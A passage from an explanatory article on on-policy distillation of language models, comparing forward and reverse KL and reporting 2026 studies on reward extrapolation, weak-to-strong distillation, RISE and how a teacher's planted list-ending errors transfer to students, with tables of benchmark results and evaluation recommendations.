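**reverse KL = Σ q log(q/p)**

Forward KL is large when the student rarely does something that the teacher often does, and reverse KL is large when the student often does something that the teacher rarely does. Suppose a teacher ends a list too early 20% of the time and the student 0.1%. The forward KL is 0.88 and the reverse KL is 0.22. If the student made the error 20% of the time and the teacher 0.1%, the two values would swap.

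### Scaling the change from base to teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, introduced a method called reward extrapolation. It starts with a base model and a teacher, which in the simplest case is the same model after reinforcement learning. The method treats the change between them as a direction and multiplies it by a factor λ:

**log target = log base + λ × (log teacher − log base) + constant**

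The constant makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The same formula can be written as

**target ∝ teacher^λ × base^(1 − λ).**

When λ = 1, the base cancels out and the target is the teacher, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. When λ is greater than 1, the target lies beyond the teacher.

The table applies the formula to two binary choices. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of a correct step from 50% to 80% in one, and the probability of an error from 5% to 20% in the other.

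| λ | Correct step | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 50% | 5% |
| 1 (teacher) | 80% | 20% |
| 1.25 | 85% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 35% |
| 2 | 94% | 54% |

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of an option divided by the probability of the alternative. For the correct step, the odds are 4 for the teacher and 1 for the base, so at λ = 1.25 the target odds are 4^1.25 × 1^(−0.25) = 5.66, a probability of 85%. For the error, the target odds are 0.25^1.25 × (1/19)^(−0.25) = 0.37, a probability of 27%.

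If reinforcement learning had instead reduced an error from 40% to 20%, the same factor would reduce it further, to about 16%. The formula contains only the two models' probabilities, so it extrapolates skills and faults alike. Extrapolation helps if most of what the teacher learned was an improvement, and only an outside check can show whether it was.

### Students that beat their teachers

Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics problems and another on 25,000 programming problems, then distilled each teacher into the original model. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

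| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens on which the teacher and base differ greatly for reasons unrelated to quality. With λ = 1.25, they also distilled the two specialist teachers into one student that outperformed both, scoring 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming.

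The student may have beaten its teacher only because the teacher stopped training too soon. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher to 46.9%, still below the student, but a teacher trained for 1,200 steps reached 51.9%, well above the earlier teacher's student. When Yang and colleagues repeated the distillation with longer-trained teachers, the student's lead shrank to 0.3 points in mathematics but grew from 0.9 to 1.2 points in programming. In mathematics, extrapolation may therefore be a quick way to get some of the gains from longer reinforcement learning.

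Extrapolation also helped when the teacher was much larger than the student, but the student still scored lower than the teacher. In mathematics, a 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7%, while its 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6% with λ = 1 and 45.3% with λ = 1.25. The base in the formula was the student's starting model, so the direction from base to teacher mixed what the teacher had learned in training with other differences between a large and a small model. In a separate test with smaller models, using an earlier version of the teacher as the base gave better results.

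### Planting an error in the teacher

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) tested which of a teacher's errors pass to its student. The models had to score eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and return a list of all eight. The researchers fine-tuned teachers on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. These teachers ended the list early in 19% to 22% of sampled answers, but their students almost never did.

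The students trained for 42 steps on their own answers, with either forward or reverse KL and otherwise the same settings. The table shows how many percentage points their error rates rose with λ = 1.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4% | +13.4 | less than +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8% | +19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0% | +19.7 | less than +0.05 |
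| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8% | +23.4 | 0 |

The researchers found the same contrast when teachers repeated an item in the list, and for two kinds of error in database queries.

Reverse KL transfers a rare error slowly because its push depends on how often the student already makes the error. If the teacher makes an error with probability p and the student with probability q, each visit to that decision changes the logarithm of the student's odds of making the error in proportion to

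**forward KL: 2(p − q)**

**reverse KL: 2q(1 − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q).**

With p = 20% and q = 0.07%, the forward push is about 0.4 and the reverse push about 0.008, roughly 50 times smaller. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues increased the reverse push at this one decision to the size of the forward push and changed nothing else in the training. The error then transferred in every run, for both pairs of models. With Qwen3, tripling the reverse push was enough to transfer the error, so the margin of protection is small. The formula correctly predicts which method transfers the error sooner, but not how long the transfer takes.

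### Reverse KL delays errors

Reverse KL doesn't block errors permanently. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 students began making the error about as often as the teacher, while the other five almost never made it. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students acquired it. These runs used a tenth of the learning rate that Yang and colleagues had used. At the higher rate, the error appeared in five of eight Qwen3 runs within 42 steps and then mostly disappeared.

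A student that already makes the error, even rarely, can pick it up quickly. A Qwen3 student that made the error in 0.11% of answers before distillation usually acquired it within 42 steps, but one that made it in 0.05% mostly did not. For a larger Qwen3.5 student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

Extrapolation then raised the student's error rate above the teacher's. One student started with an error rate of 1.3%, and its teacher's rate was 19.4%. The student ended at about 21% with λ = 1 and about 49% with λ = 1.4, where the extrapolation formula predicts about 44%. When a student almost never made the error at the start, λ = 1.4 usually left its rate near zero over 42 steps, because extrapolation mainly amplifies changes that have already begun.

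Distilling from a faulty teacher can correct one error in the student while introducing another. Li and colleagues prepared a student that often continued lists past the eighth item. The faulty teacher corrected this, but the student also began ending lists too early, in 9% of answers with λ = 1 and 95% with λ = 1.4. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overruns just as well and caused almost no early endings.

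Each of these errors depended on a single choice of token, and real faults may spread differently. In a much longer mathematics run, students trained with reverse KL adopted many of their teacher's phrases that had not appeared in 1,024 of their own earlier answers. Whether reverse KL also delays the learning of rare but useful behaviours is an open question. The formula for the push applies to faults and useful behaviours alike, so a developer who relies on the delay to keep faults out may also lose some of the teacher's skills.

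### Checking sampled answers

Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely token. If a student ends a list early 20% of the time, continuing is still the more likely choice, so greedy decoding doesn't show the error. On Qwen3, almost all greedy answers remained valid even when students made the error in sampled answers as often as the teacher did. On Llama and Olmo, the share of valid greedy answers fell by a few points. Greedy decoding helped the chess models avoid blunders, but here it hides a fault that users may still encounter.

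Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking sampled answers as well as greedy ones, and measuring how often the student already makes each of the teacher's known errors before distillation. A 95% chance of seeing an error at least once requires 14 sampled answers if the error rate is 20%, but about 3,000 if it is 0.1%, which is close to the rate at which reverse KL began to transfer the error.

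Their third recommendation is to give invalid answers a score of zero. In each of 13 groups that contained both healthy and faulty versions of a model, the researchers picked the version with the best rankings. When they counted only answers that a program could read, they picked a faulty version in 8 groups, about twice as often as a random choice would. When unreadable answers scored zero, they never picked a faulty one. Thirteen groups are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that leaving out a model's failures can make it look better.

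### Learning from smaller models

Reinforcement learning is expensive for large models, and the largest have no bigger teacher to learn from. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model instead and transfer the change to a large one:

**target ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)^α**

Reward extrapolation has the same form, base × (teacher/base)^λ, but with the large model in place of the first base. The student learns from the difference between two small models instead of from a weak model's labels.

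Suppose training raised the small model's probability of a correct step from 50% to 80%, which multiplies its odds by 4. If the large model takes that step 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5, and with α = 1 the target odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6. The target probability is about 86%, higher than either model's own.

The researchers used a small model with 4 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion.

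| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 14.9% | 54.8% |
| Small model after training (teacher) | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| Student before distillation | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Student that copied the teacher | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| Student trained with the new method | 51.8% | 60.9% |

The student beat its teacher in mathematics but not in programming. The teacher was smaller than the student but started out far better at mathematics, so calling it weak is a little misleading.

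In a stricter test, Yu and colleagues took the difference between two ordinary models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both worse than the student. The student still improved from 17.0% to 23.0% in mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% in programming. They also compared a single small model's probabilities given a correct hint with those given a wrong one, which raised the student's original scores to 18.4% and 58.7%. This method needs known solutions to the training problems.

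### Extrapolating a model's own training

A model's own earlier version can serve as the base. Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, repeat three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning updates the model, using rewards for correct answers.
2. The method extends the change from an earlier version to the current one, which creates an artificial teacher. The factor starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 during training.
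3. The current model learns from this teacher on the answers it has already written.

In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 62.5% and 62.7% with two variants of the method, compared with 60.0% with reinforcement learning alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 50.2% and 49.2%, compared with 45.4%. The smaller model also solved a larger share of problems at least once in 16 attempts. On one competition, this share rose by 9.6 points while average accuracy rose by 6.3, so the method did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

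When the researchers removed the rewards and let the model extrapolate from its own distillation, training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on one mathematics test fell to 2.4%, and answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to the 8,000-token limit. Without the rewards as an outside check, each cycle amplified the previous one's changes.

Even with rewards, the safe factor shrank as training continued. Extending the change by a factor of 2 improved accuracy by 7.3 points after 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, but reduced it by about 15 points after 100 steps. Using the extended model without distilling it gave almost no average improvement.

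### Which gains count?

A legitimate gain requires a test that doesn't depend on the teacher's output. The mathematics tests meet this requirement because a program compares each final answer with a known one, and the programming benchmarks meet it by running tests on the student's code. The teachers were trained with rewards from the same kinds of check, but on different problems. A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and programming tests can accept incorrect code, so these results are stronger evidence of correct outputs than of sound methods.

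By this standard, Yang and colleagues' students made small gains over their first teachers in both subjects. The 0.3-point lead over the longer-trained mathematics teacher is too small to count without a margin of error. Yu and colleagues' student scored 3 points higher than its teacher in mathematics but no higher in programming. In the experiment with the two weaker models, the student was better than both before training, so its gain should be measured from its own earlier score. Li, Yavuz and Joty used no outside teacher, so they compared their method with reinforcement learning alone. Their extra steps made training take 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

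Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, so their results don't show whether the students lost other abilities. After training on mathematics alone, Yu and colleagues' student scored 56.5% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 51.8% for its teacher and 38.9% for the student before distillation. Its smaller lead over the teacher on a test of following instructions (27.0% against 26.0%) is weaker evidence of a gain. Li, Yavuz and Joty's models did slightly better on average in science, general knowledge and following instructions than models trained with reinforcement learning alone, though one 8-billion-parameter version followed instructions slightly less well than before training (81.3% against 82.4%).

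Longer answers make the mathematics gains harder to interpret. Li, Jiang and colleagues repeated Yang and colleagues' method with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, then tested the student on two competitions with different limits on answer length.

| λ | Accuracy, 16,000-token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy, 32,000-token limit | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
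| 1 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 39.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 36.7% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 34.6% | 62.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 71.1% | 45.4% | 3.9% |

Larger values of λ look harmful with the shorter limit but helpful up to 1.5 with the longer one, although the longer-limit row comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues found gains with the shorter limit, so the effect probably also depends on the models and the amount of training. The teacher scored about 57% with the shorter limit and wasn't tested with the longer one, so the table doesn't show a student beating its teacher. A fair comparison would give both models the same limits and report how many tokens they used, because longer answers take more time and computing power.

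Whether a student has improved can also depend on whether the score counts its inherited errors. In another of Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a weaker student learned to rank products from the faulty teacher with forward KL. The ranking score of its greedy answers rose from 0.62 to about 0.7 out of 1, but in the later stages of training it ended 18% to 21% of its sampled lists early. When those lists were given a score of zero, its average on sampled answers fell by 0.055 over training. With reverse KL, the same student's average rose by 0.090 and none of its sampled lists ended early.
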